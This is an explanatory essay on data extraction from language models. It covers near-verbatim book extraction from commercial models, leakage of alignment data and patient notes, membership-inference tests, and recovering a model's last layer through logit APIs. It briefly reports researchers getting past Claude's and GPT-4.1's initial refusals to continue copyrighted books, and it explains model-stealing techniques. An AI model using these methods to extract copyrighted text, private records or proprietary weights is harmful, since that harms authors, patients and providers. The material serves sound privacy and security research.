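Fifty tokens are only a couple of sentences, but in a study published in January 2026, researchers tried to extract entire books from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tested thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked for more. They supplied none of the book's text beyond that opening. Claude and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers got past an initial refusal.

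Over such lengths, an exact-match rule is too strict, because a single changed comma would spoil a chapter. The researchers instead looked for runs of identical words in the output and the book. They joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded anything under 20 words. Next they joined the remaining pieces across gaps of up to ten words and kept only blocks with at least 100 matching words. If $m$ is the number of matching words in these blocks and $|B|$ the number of words in the book, then

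$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

The rule does not count words in the gaps or repetitions of a passage already matched. It therefore probably misses some copying, but it is unlikely to count coincidental matches.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
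| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

A detailed list in the paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for these runs, at 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion, because no model would write thousands of words of a novel in the right order by chance.

This book was unusual. Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but recall was below 10% in 34 of the 45 runs in the appendix. As with the retrieval stores, a lower percentage can represent more text when the source is longer. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is much longer than Harry Potter, came to about 3,700 words, while GPT-4.1 produced roughly 3,200 words from Harry Potter.

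Recall, like the measures for system prompts, does not fall when the model adds text of its own. In the *Game of Thrones* run, Grok generated 251,025 words, of which 1.5% counted as copied. The models often filled the rest of their output with invented scenes that used the original characters and plot. A reader without the book would have found it very hard to tell the copied passages from the invented ones.

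As a negative control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue its opening, which supports the claim that the method doesn't produce matches for books outside a model's training data. But all four also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel in a widely circulated collection of pirated books, so a failure doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data.

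The control is less useful for ruling out web access. A model that could search might find pirated copies of Harry Potter but no free copy of a novel published weeks earlier, which would produce the same pattern of results. The test setup is better evidence. The researchers used the providers' APIs, where a developer normally has to switch on web search, and the settings they list include response length and repetition penalties but no search tool. A log showing that the model made no tool calls would rule out search. The researchers also mention obtaining four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through ChatGPT's website, where search is harder to exclude, but they left such trials out of their results.

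The researchers also cite earlier, independent evidence that Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of the same Harry Potter book. That model can run on a computer disconnected from the internet, so the text must come from the model itself.

The researchers claim that all four models memorised the passages they reproduced, and that those passages were therefore in the training data. They extend this claim to a whole book only in the four cases where Claude produced nearly all of it. They decline to rank the models, because they used different settings for each one and mostly reported the run that produced the most text. GPT-4.1, for example, scored low, but it usually refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers obtained more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. They leave the legal consequences to the courts, some of which have begun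 to rule on them.

These models are no longer their makers' latest, and a provider can change its filters at any time. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a later study, reports that fine-tuning can bring out verbatim recall of copyrighted books. Its researchers fine-tuned three models, including GPT-4o, on some of an author's books and tested them on others, using plot summaries as prompts. If the test books had been in the fine-tuning data, the models might only have repeated what they had just been taught. The study's coverage figures combine the passages found in 100 attempts per excerpt, so they aren't comparable with the recall from a single run.

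### Is similar text extracted text?

After training a model on general text, developers use smaller, carefully chosen sets of questions and answers to teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. Word-for-word matching suits novels, but it can miss leaks of these sets, even though a competitor could train its own model on a close paraphrase of them.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that string matching misses most of the alignment data that leaks. They generated text with OLMo 2 13B, whose training data are public, and compared each output with its nearest neighbour among 939,000 instruction examples. Almost nothing counted as memorised under a common rule that requires 90% similarity in spelling. They found far more when they used embeddings with a threshold of 0.95, and they estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation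 by at least a factor of ten.

In one of their examples, the model produced a multiple-choice question asking for the value of $12^3\times 6^4\div 432$. The training set contains the same question with the same correct answer, but the four wrong answers are different. The pair scored 0.986 by embedding and only 0.699 by spelling, so the usual rule would reject it.

It is hard to believe that the model came up with this question independently. The worked solution in the training set has lost its formatting, so $12^3$ appears as "(12)3" and $6^4$ as "64". The best evidence of memorisation is that the model's version contains the same errors. A model that had only learned to write this kind of question would be unlikely to make them.

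An embedding score can't make that distinction. Barbero and colleagues chose the 0.95 threshold by hand after looking at examples, and they acknowledge that the choice affects the measured rate. School maths questions follow a few standard forms, so the score needs a baseline, as with generic system prompts. An equally large set of similar questions that the model never trained on could provide one.

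Whether similar text is good enough evidence depends on the claim. Barbero and colleagues trained another model on the generated examples and recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance, which supports their argument that a developer can lose a competitive advantage this way. Relying on similarity would be dangerous for a claim about a particular record, because near-identical entries like Mrs Patel's and Mr Jones's would probably score very high when compared with each other.

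The method has so far been shown to work only on open models. It requires control over the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer, which closed services don't normally allow.

### Private facts and standard phrases

Verbatim matching can also exaggerate a leak. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They then gave it different amounts of information about a patient, asked it to write a clinical note, and looked for runs of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in that patient's real notes.

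When the model was given only what an appointment reminder might contain, such as the patient's name, date of birth and doctor, 95.9% of the generated notes included copied text. But 36% of the copied tokens belonged to templates, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. In the section that reviews each part of the body, templates made up about 87.5% of the copied tokens.

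The researchers also searched the whole training set for each copied passage. They found that 45% of the passages occurred in more than one patient's notes, and nearly 5% occurred in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The shared passages averaged about 51 words, compared with the roughly 38 that the standard test requires, so a longer threshold would not have removed them. To show that a patient's private information leaked, a tester has to check that the passage is medically revealing and occurs in no one else's notes.

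Copied text can also be a misleading record. More than a quarter of the continuous copied passages joined genuine pieces of different notes about the same patient, so a reader could easily take a symptom from one visit and a treatment from another for a single event.

A model can also disclose a diagnosis without copying a sentence. Ronaghi and colleagues used a judge model to look for six sensitive diagnoses in the generated notes. Because a model might infer a diagnosis from someone's age and sex, they compared patients in the training set with similar patients outside it. Their score was the probability that a patient with the diagnosis would rank above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

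With the appointment details, the abortion score was 0.91 for patients in the training set and about 0.62 for the others. The HIV scores were 0.82 and about 0.50. These differences are good evidence that the model had learned facts about particular patients. When the researchers supplied only public information, such as age and occupation, the two groups' scores did not differ on average. Any correct diagnoses in that test were probably guesses from general patterns.

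These scores cover only notes that mentioned the diagnosis in question, and about half the patients in each comparison had it. Fewer than 1% of patients in the training set had HIV. Given the appointment details, the model was right every time it attributed HIV to a patient in the test, but among ordinary patients false alarms could outnumber true cases, as with guesses about a shared cache. The researchers tested the model before the further training that turns such a model into a chat assistant. That training might make it less likely to continue a note verbatim or more likely to answer a direct question about a patient.

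## What does it show to detect that a text is present without getting it out?

Membership inference would tell someone who already has a text only whether it is present in a model's training data, a retrieval store or a system prompt. The patient who wrote a forum post about her night in a Leeds hospital may want to know whether a provider trained a model on it, even if no assistant ever recites it. A wholesaler with a copy of a price memo may want to know whether the memo is in the pharmacy's retrieval store, and the pharmacy may suspect that a rival's assistant uses the pharmacy's own system prompt.

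Such a test gives the text a score and compares the score with a threshold, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) sets out. For training data, the simplest score is the average log-probability that the model gives to the $n$ tokens of the text $x$:

$$T(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so a high score suggests that $x$ was one of them. The *true-positive rate* is the share of present texts that score above the threshold, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of absent texts that do.

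Suppose the true-positive rate is 5% and the false-positive rate is 1%, which is roughly what good tests achieve on large training sets. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after a positive result}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

A positive result therefore multiplies the odds that the text is present by five. The resulting probability depends on how likely the text was to be present before the test.

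| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 49% |
| 10% | 36% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.96% |

A negative result barely lowers the probability that a text is present, because the test misses 95% of the texts that are. A provider therefore can't use a negative result to clear itself.

### How well the tests work on training data

The simple score mostly measures how predictable a text is. A medicine leaflet scores high whether or not the model trained on it. Better tests compare the model with *reference models* that did not train on the text.

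*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the strongest methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The method trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and used 128 reference models for most of the attacks. They report the *AUC*, the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one that wasn't in it, where 0.5 is chance. When the models went through their training data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed between 0.547 and 0.699. Ten passes raised it to 0.797 for one model.

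Half of the candidate texts were in the training set. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for one model, 287 were not in the training set, so even the test's most confident answers were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Nobody outside a provider could train 128 copies of a commercial model, and a test that needs less computation would probably do worse.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment with an even better reference model. The researchers repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, whose developer has published the data and their order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the data. They compared the result with the developer's own model, which had seen the same data in the same order except for the passages that the inserted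 documents replaced.

In 85% of the 4,832 pairs in which the model saw a new document once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. But the average gain was only about 2% per token, less than the typical variation between pairs. The test's AUC was 0.767, while without a reference model no score had an AUC above 0.566. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. At that rate, 79% of positive results would be correct if half of all candidates were in the training data, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were.

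Some types of document were easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type, the test found 52% of posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also made detection easier. The test found 79% of papers that the researchers had inserted eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

Collections are much easier to detect than single documents. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public version of the model. A publisher with hundreds of leaflets therefore has a much better chance of detecting training on its texts than a patient with one post, provided the publisher also has comparable texts that the model was not trained on.

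These results come from models with about a billion parameters or fewer and may not hold for the largest ones. Texts used in fine-tuning can be easier to detect. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 for its best method across six sets of texts. On one set, the method detected 19.8% of the texts used in fine-tuning while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the pharmacy fine-tuned a model on its old chats, someone with a copy of one chat would have a better chance of confirming that it was included.

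### Can a positive result prove that a provider used a text?

All these experiments had a known false-positive rate because the researchers controlled the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider accusing a commercial provider cannot know this rate. (This Zhang is not the one who tested system prompts.)

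To convince a judge, the Leeds patient would have to show that her test would rarely accuse a provider that had not used her post. If $D$ is the provider's training set and $\tau$ the threshold, the rate she needs is

$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim\mathrm{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\left[\,T(f,x)\ge\tau\,\right]$$

This is the probability that a model $f$, trained on everything except her post $x$, would still score above the threshold. She could measure it by training such models many times, but she doesn't have $D$ and couldn't afford the computing power.

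Substituting other texts that the model can't have seen, such as posts written after its training ended, can give misleading results. Newer posts mention newer events and may differ in style, so the model could rank the older post higher without having trained on it. Banaei and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues in which classifiers that never consulted the model beat published membership tests on several benchmarks just by spotting differences between the two groups of texts.

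Choosing posts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces this problem, but it can't help with a post from 2019. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, and the provider may have collected that site much earlier. Even perfectly matched texts don't give the rate in the formula, because the patient's post might happen to be unusually easy for the model to predict while its predictions on all the others are normal.

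An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" is as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it would have been trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles that people wrote about Harry Potter after publication.

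Banaei and colleagues found a similar effect without any quotation or imitation. Training a model on some scientific papers also made papers it had never seen more probable. When they compared thirteen unseen papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not have corrected this error.

Zhang and colleagues accept some forms of proof. One is a random canary. Suppose the forum had added a random nine-digit number to the patient's post, hidden in the page's code where only automated collectors would find it. The tester ranks the number among all billion possible ones, as Carlini and colleagues did to measure exposure. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible numbers, then the chance that the planted number ranks among the top $k$ without the model having trained on it is

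$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Any model has at most $k$ numbers in its top $k$, and the forum chose its number at random, independently of the model. A rank within the top 1,000 would therefore have a false-positive rate of at most one in a million, and an exposure of $e$ bits corresponds to a rate of $2^{-e}$.

Random choice can also solve the problem of comparison texts, as the coin flips in the OLMo experiment did. A forum owner could set aside thirteen pairs of similar new posts and flip a coin to decide which post in each pair to publish. If a provider never trained on the forum, each published post has an even chance of scoring higher than its partner. The published posts would then score higher in eleven or more pairs only about 1.1% of the time. A poor reference model would make the test less likely to detect training, but it would not raise this false-positive rate. The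 owner would still have to make sure that nobody quoted the published posts elsewhere.

Both methods require preparation before the provider collects the data, so neither can help with an ordinary post from 2019. For that post, Zhang and colleagues seem right that a high score gives the patient grounds for suspicion but not a measured error rate. They accept verbatim extraction as proof, so the sixty matching words from the previous section would be far better evidence.

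### Testing for a document in a retrieval store

A retrieval store is easier to test because the model receives the document's actual text. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start with the document and have a language model write thirty yes-or-no questions about its details. Each question opens with a short summary to help the retriever find the document. Another model, which has the document, supplies the correct answers. If $r_i$ is the application's answer to question $i$ and $g_i$ the correct one, the score is

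$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[r_i=g_i]-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r_i=\text{"I don't know"}]\right)$$

Each correct answer adds a point and each "I don't know" subtracts $\lambda$ points. The test detected between 26% and 91% of stored documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, across three collections of scientific and medical documents and four different models. At the 91% detection rate, a positive result multiplies the odds that a document is stored by about 90.

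Naseh and colleagues found that in many cases the model could answer questions about a document without access to it, although the questions were supposed to be answerable only with the document. One question, written from a paper about robots, asks whether spherical robots typically have a sealed outer shell, which a model could easily know from training.

This can greatly raise the number of false positives. Suppose the wholesaler counts 25 correct answers out of 30 as a positive result. A model that guessed every answer would reach that score in about one test in 6,000, but a model that already knew enough to have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly would reach it 43% of the time. If the wholesaler knew which model the pharmacy used, he could check for this by asking it the same questions without the retrieval store.

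Other documents in the store can cause the same error. Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from their test stores, but a real pharmacy's store may hold several leaflets with almost identical facts. The test might then show that the store contains the information but not that it contains this particular leaflet. A price memo with unusual figures is a better target because other documents are less likely to contain them.

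Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, replace the yes-or-no questions with five open ones. They split each answer into separate claims and check whether the document supports them. The best AUC was 0.991. Open questions get more information from each reply, but the document can also support a general claim that the model learned in training.

### Testing for a known system prompt

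The pharmacy can test its suspicion about the rival by running its own prompt on what it believes is the same model. It sends the same questions to both assistants and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. It then shuffles the answers between the sets thousands of times, measuring the difference after each shuffle. If the real difference is larger than 99% of the shuffled differences, the assistants probably behave differently.

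Such a result would not clear the rival, which could be using the stolen prompt with a newer model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for whether an API serves the model it claims to, and counts any observable deviation as a difference, including one due to fine-tuning or a replaced model. Finding no difference would not prove theft either, since two pharmacies may well have written similar instructions.

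The ranking argument for canaries would give firmer evidence. Before launch, the pharmacy could write twenty versions of its prompt that differ in arbitrary details, such as the order in which the assistant lists side effects, and choose one at random. If it later suspects the rival, it can rank all twenty by how closely the answers they produce match the rival's. If the rival had never come across the pharmacy's prompt or answers, the chosen version would rank first at most one time in twenty, and less often if there were more versions. But the rival could also pick up the details by training its model on the assistant's public answers, without ever having the prompt.

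*PromptCOS* (2025) plants a stronger signal. It adjusts the prompt and a verification question together, so that an assistant using the prompt gives a recognisable answer to that question. The owner then needs only the text of the answer to check whether the assistant is using the prompt. As with any canary, the owner has to add the signal before the theft.

### Why low detectability does not mean low extraction risk

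*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that the risk of membership inference is different from the risk of extraction, although developers sometimes use membership tests to judge how easily someone could extract training data. Let $p_0$ be the probability that a model produces a text if it hasn't trained on it, and $p_1$ the probability if it has. Membership inference depends on how much larger $p_1$ is than $p_0$, while extraction depends only on $p_1$.

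In the fifty-token examples from the previous section, suppose training raises the average token probability from 0.3 to 0.6 in the hospital story and from 0.95 to 0.96 in the software licence.

| Text | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Increase | Tries needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital story | $7\times10^{-27}$ | $8\times10^{-12}$ | About $10^{15}$ times | More than 100 billion |
| Software licence | 8% | 13% | 1.7 times | About 8 |

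Training on the story leaves a large trace in the model, but nobody could extract the text. The licence is easy to extract, even though training on it made little difference.

The same gap affects *differential privacy*, a way of training that limits how much any one text can change the model. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter. Leaving out a small error term, Liu and colleagues use this bound:

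$$p_1\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/p_0}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a very strict setting, someone guessing whether a text was in the training set would be right at most 52.5% of the time. But if the model would produce the text 90% of the time even without training on it, $p_1$ can still be as high as 91% under the bound. A provider could therefore truthfully report that membership tests on its model do little better than chance, while the model could still reproduce a copyrighted passage.

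A text can also be detectable but hard to extract. Hayes and colleagues checked the 713 members among their highest-scoring texts and could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether the two risks go together, and Liu and colleagues convincingly attribute the disagreement to the different scores the studies used. Some used raw scores, which reflect $p_1$ and therefore rise with extraction risk. Others corrected the score for how predictable the text was, which brings it closer to the ratio of $p_1$ to $p_0$. In tests on a model fine-tuned on Enron emails, the raw scores matched extraction risk more closely than the corrected ones.

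Liu and colleagues propose measuring extraction risk directly, by the number of queries it takes. An API is *$(l,b)$-inextractable* if an attacker would need at least $2^b$ queries on average to obtain any protected passage of $l$ tokens. If the most exposed passage has a probability of $p^*$ per query, then

$$b=-\log_2 p^*$$

For a passage that appears once in 1,000 tries, $b$ is about 10. To avoid understating the risk, the estimate assumes an attacker who picks the best sampling settings for every token. If the correct token is the model's third choice, this attacker gets it at most a third of the time. Real attackers don't know the correct token's rank, so the actual risk is usually lower.

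### When presence is the harm

Detecting that a patient's record is in a disease registry can reveal the diagnosis, whereas detecting a leaflet in a pharmacy's data store reveals almost nothing, because every pharmacy has leaflets. An attacker who holds only an appointment letter that names no illness can learn the illness by detecting that letter in the data store of an HIV clinic's assistant. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) uses hospital discharge records as an example of data where membership itself is sensitive. A clinic that blocks every attempt to copy its records could still leak a diagnosis this way.

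False positives do harm here too. Few insurance applicants are patients at the clinic, so an insurer that tested every applicant's hospital letters against the clinic's assistant could turn down more people without HIV than with it.

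## What counts as obtaining a model's parameters?

The provider keeps the parameters of the pharmacy's model on its own servers, and customers who chat with the assistant never receive them. Someone who claims to have stolen the model could mean four different things, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What the claimant may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weight files | The files match the provider's, byte for byte or number for number | Nothing that matters for running the model |
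| Some of the exact parameters | The recovered numbers agree with the provider's values | All the other parameters |
| A fact about the parameters, such as the model's width | A measurement of the outputs, ideally confirmed by the provider | The value of any single parameter |
| A second model that behaves like the first | The two models agree on fresh inputs, more often than unrelated models would | Every one of the original parameters |

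### Copies of the weight files

A weight file stores a model's parameters as a long list of numbers. At two bytes each, 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes. If a provider suspects that a file circulating online is a copy of its own, it can compare the *cryptographic hashes* of the two files. A hash is a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so matching hashes show that the files are identical.

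Different codes don't rule out theft, because a thief can save the same parameters in another format, for example by rounding each one to 8 bits. The provider then has to compare the parameters themselves. Rounded values would still closely match the originals across billions of entries, whereas the values of two models trained separately from random starting values would not. A thief could also reorder the model's internal units without changing its answers, so the provider would have to undo any reordering before comparing.

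An outsider who has the suspect file but not the original can run the suspect file and compare its token probabilities with those from the provider's API. Agreement to several decimal places on many new prompts would be strong evidence that the file is real.

Someone can copy a parameter file without sending the model any messages, so the copying wouldn't appear in the chat logs. The provider would have to check its storage access records. Zhao and colleagues consider the danger greater for models on phones and other devices, which an attacker may physically hold. They also think it is still impractical to recover all the parameters of a billion-parameter model by reverse engineering. Anyone who has the complete parameters of a large commercial model therefore almost certainly got them from a file.

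### What the last layer gives away

A small part of the parameters can leak through the API because of the fixed matrix that turns a model's internal vector into logits. If $g$ is the vector and $W$ the matrix, the logits are

$$z=Wg$$

If the vocabulary has $l$ tokens and the vector $g$ has $h$ numbers, $W$ has $l$ rows and $h$ columns. The number $h$ is called the model's *width*. (In the section on system prompts, $h$ was the vector itself.) The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's early open models, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000.

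In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this difference in size to recover the last layer of commercial models. A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows how the method works. The table gives its matrix and the logits for three prompts, whose internal vectors are $(3,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,-1)$.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
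|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| avoid | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| ask | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| wait | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the three columns of logits. The third column equals the first minus the second, so it adds nothing new. The same would happen with a fourth prompt or a hundredth, because every column is a mixture of the two columns of $W$. The number of independent columns, or *rank*, is two, and that is the model's width. In general, if $Q$ is the table of logits from $n$ prompts and $H$ contains their internal vectors, then

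$$Q=WH,\qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q)\le h$$

The rank reaches $h$ once there are enough varied prompts.

The logits also reveal most of $W$. The first two columns of logits are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\\4&3\\5&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=WG$$

The outsider therefore has $W$ multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix $G$. His row for "take" is $(3,1)$ when the real one is $(1,0)$. More prompts would not help him find $G$, because

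$$Wg=(WG)(G^{-1}g)$$

A model with the matrix $WG$ and suitably altered internal vectors would produce exactly the same logits as the real model, whose matrix is $W$. But the relations between tokens are the same in both matrices. In each, the row for "ask" is the sum of the rows for "take" and "avoid".

Computers round numbers, so the extra columns of a real table are never exact mixtures of the others. The researchers used *singular value decomposition*, which breaks the table into independent directions and gives each a size. The sizes drop sharply after the $h$-th direction, because everything beyond it comes from rounding errors. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of large directions rose with each query and levelled off at 2,048, the model's true width. The first $h$ directions, scaled by their sizes, also give $WG$.

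For LLaMA 7B, $W$ has $4{,}096\times32{,}000$ entries, about 131 million, or roughly 2% of the model's parameters. The unknown matrix $G$ has $4{,}096^2$ entries, so about 17 million numbers remain undetermined even within that 2%. The rest of the model includes nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer.

### The test on OpenAI's models

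In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned a full list of logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to stop a model using certain words. By combining these two features, the researchers could work out the scores of all the other tokens.

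The researchers first tested the method on six open models, whose widths are public. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. A rank estimate therefore measures the number of dimensions that affect the output, which can be fewer than the model has.

OpenAI then gave them permission to test five of its models.

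| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

According to the paper's text, both attacks worked on all five models. But according to the notes to its results, the researchers did not carry out the full attack on the last three, to keep those weights secure. The evidence for recovering parameters therefore covers only ada and babbage, at a total cost under $20. The paper's often-quoted estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the cheaper of that model's two versions.

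OpenAI confirmed all five widths. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered layer with the real one. After they applied the matrix $G$ that brought the two closest together, the typical remaining error was below 0.0007.

Fitting $G$ in this way does not guarantee a good match. With LLaMA 7B, an unrelated random matrix could account for only about 13% of the variation in the real one after the same fitting, because it has only 4,096 columns to fit 32,000 rows. The recovered matrix for that model had an error of 0.00008, while a randomly initialised model differed from the real weights by 0.02. This is about as strong as evidence of partial recovery can be, because the recovered weights came from queries alone and the owner had the originals to compare them with. The researchers then deleted what they had extracted.

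OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dates OpenAI's change to about 4 March 2024. After that, adjusting a token's score no longer affected which log-probabilities the API listed. These costs and results predate the changes, so they don't measure how exposed a current model is.

### When the provider confirms nothing

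Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered almost the same method. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the sizes dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th direction. Their abstract nevertheless gives the width as about 4,096.

They chose 4,096 because designers usually make the width a power of two. They suggest that about 500 faulty outputs could have inflated the count, since each can add a direction of its own. That is plausible but still a guess, and OpenAI has not published the width it confirmed to Carlini and colleagues. The paper then estimates that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably uses around 7 billion parameters for each token, because most models of width 4,096 have about that many. This estimate is weaker, because it relies on the guessed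 width and also assumes a conventional design. The paper notes that the total number of parameters could be much higher if the model used only some of them at a time.

A provider could also deliberately make such a measurement misleading. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding meaningless columns to its last layer, without noticeably changing its predictions.

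Outputs can also reveal the precision of a model's logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred it from a single API call. The call returned twenty log probabilities, each equal to a logit minus the same unknown constant. Only some values of that constant, when added back, give twenty numbers that a given format can represent. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format. Knowing the format doesn't reveal the value of any parameter.

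The same geometry can help a provider prove that somebody else is running its weights. All of a model's possible logit lists lie in one $h$-dimensional space inside the much larger $l$-dimensional space, and Finlayson and colleagues propose using that smaller space as the model's signature. In their test, an output from one saved stage of Pythia 70M's training fitted that stage's space but not the spaces of the stages just before and after it, or of other similar models.

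If a rival sold access to the pharmacy's model under another name and its API revealed enough probabilities, the provider could check whether the rival's outputs fitted its own model's space. A hidden system prompt wouldn't disguise the match, because it changes $g$ but not $W$. A model that had merely learned to give similar answers would fail the test. But a match shows only that the two models share a last layer, which could happen innocently if both companies had started from the same open model. A failed test wouldn't rule out copying, because even slight further training of $W$ would move the space.

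### Interfaces that return less

Providers can make the rank harder to measure by adding noise to the logits. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B, whose last layer has the same dimensions as LLaMA 7B's. Very small noise left the drop at 4,096 plainly visible. When they drew fresh noise for each request, an attacker could average most of it away by repeating the same prompt about 40 times. They therefore used a secret key to make the noise depend on the model's internal vector, so repeating a prompt always gave the same noise.

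One experiment replaced the model's logits with random numbers sorted into the same order. These numbers still showed a drop at 4,096, so the order in which a model ranks its tokens is enough to leak its width.

Their best defence stretched the logits without changing their order, then added noise. It withstood every attack they tried. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 57.8% to 56.6%, whereas adding noise alone had reduced it to between 44.8% and 55.3%. However, the defence makes the probabilities much less useful to developers who need them, because on average it moved about half of the total probability to different tokens. The researchers tested it against their own attacks, so a new one might still succeed.

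A simpler restriction is to show scores for only the top few tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much this hides. Suppose the API shows raw scores for the top $K$ tokens. A hidden token can score no higher than the lowest visible score $\tau$. If $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the visible tokens, the hidden tokens together can have any probability from zero up to

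$$U=\frac{(l-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z+(l-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

For the first prompt of the toy model, an API that showed only the top two scores would reveal 5 for "wait" and 4 for "ask". Then $Z=e^5+e^4\approx203$, and

$$U=\frac{2\times54.6}{203+2\times54.6}\approx35\%$$

The outsider would know that "take" and "avoid" together have between 0% and 35% of the probability; the true figure is 10%. If the API returned probabilities instead of raw scores, he could subtract their sum from 100% and get exactly 10%, but he still wouldn't know how it is split between the two tokens.

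The restriction looks much less effective when an API returns ordinary probabilities, as many commercial APIs do. For a small Qwen3 model with the top 20 scores visible, the average upper limit was 91%, but with ordinary probabilities the uncertainty was only 17.6%.

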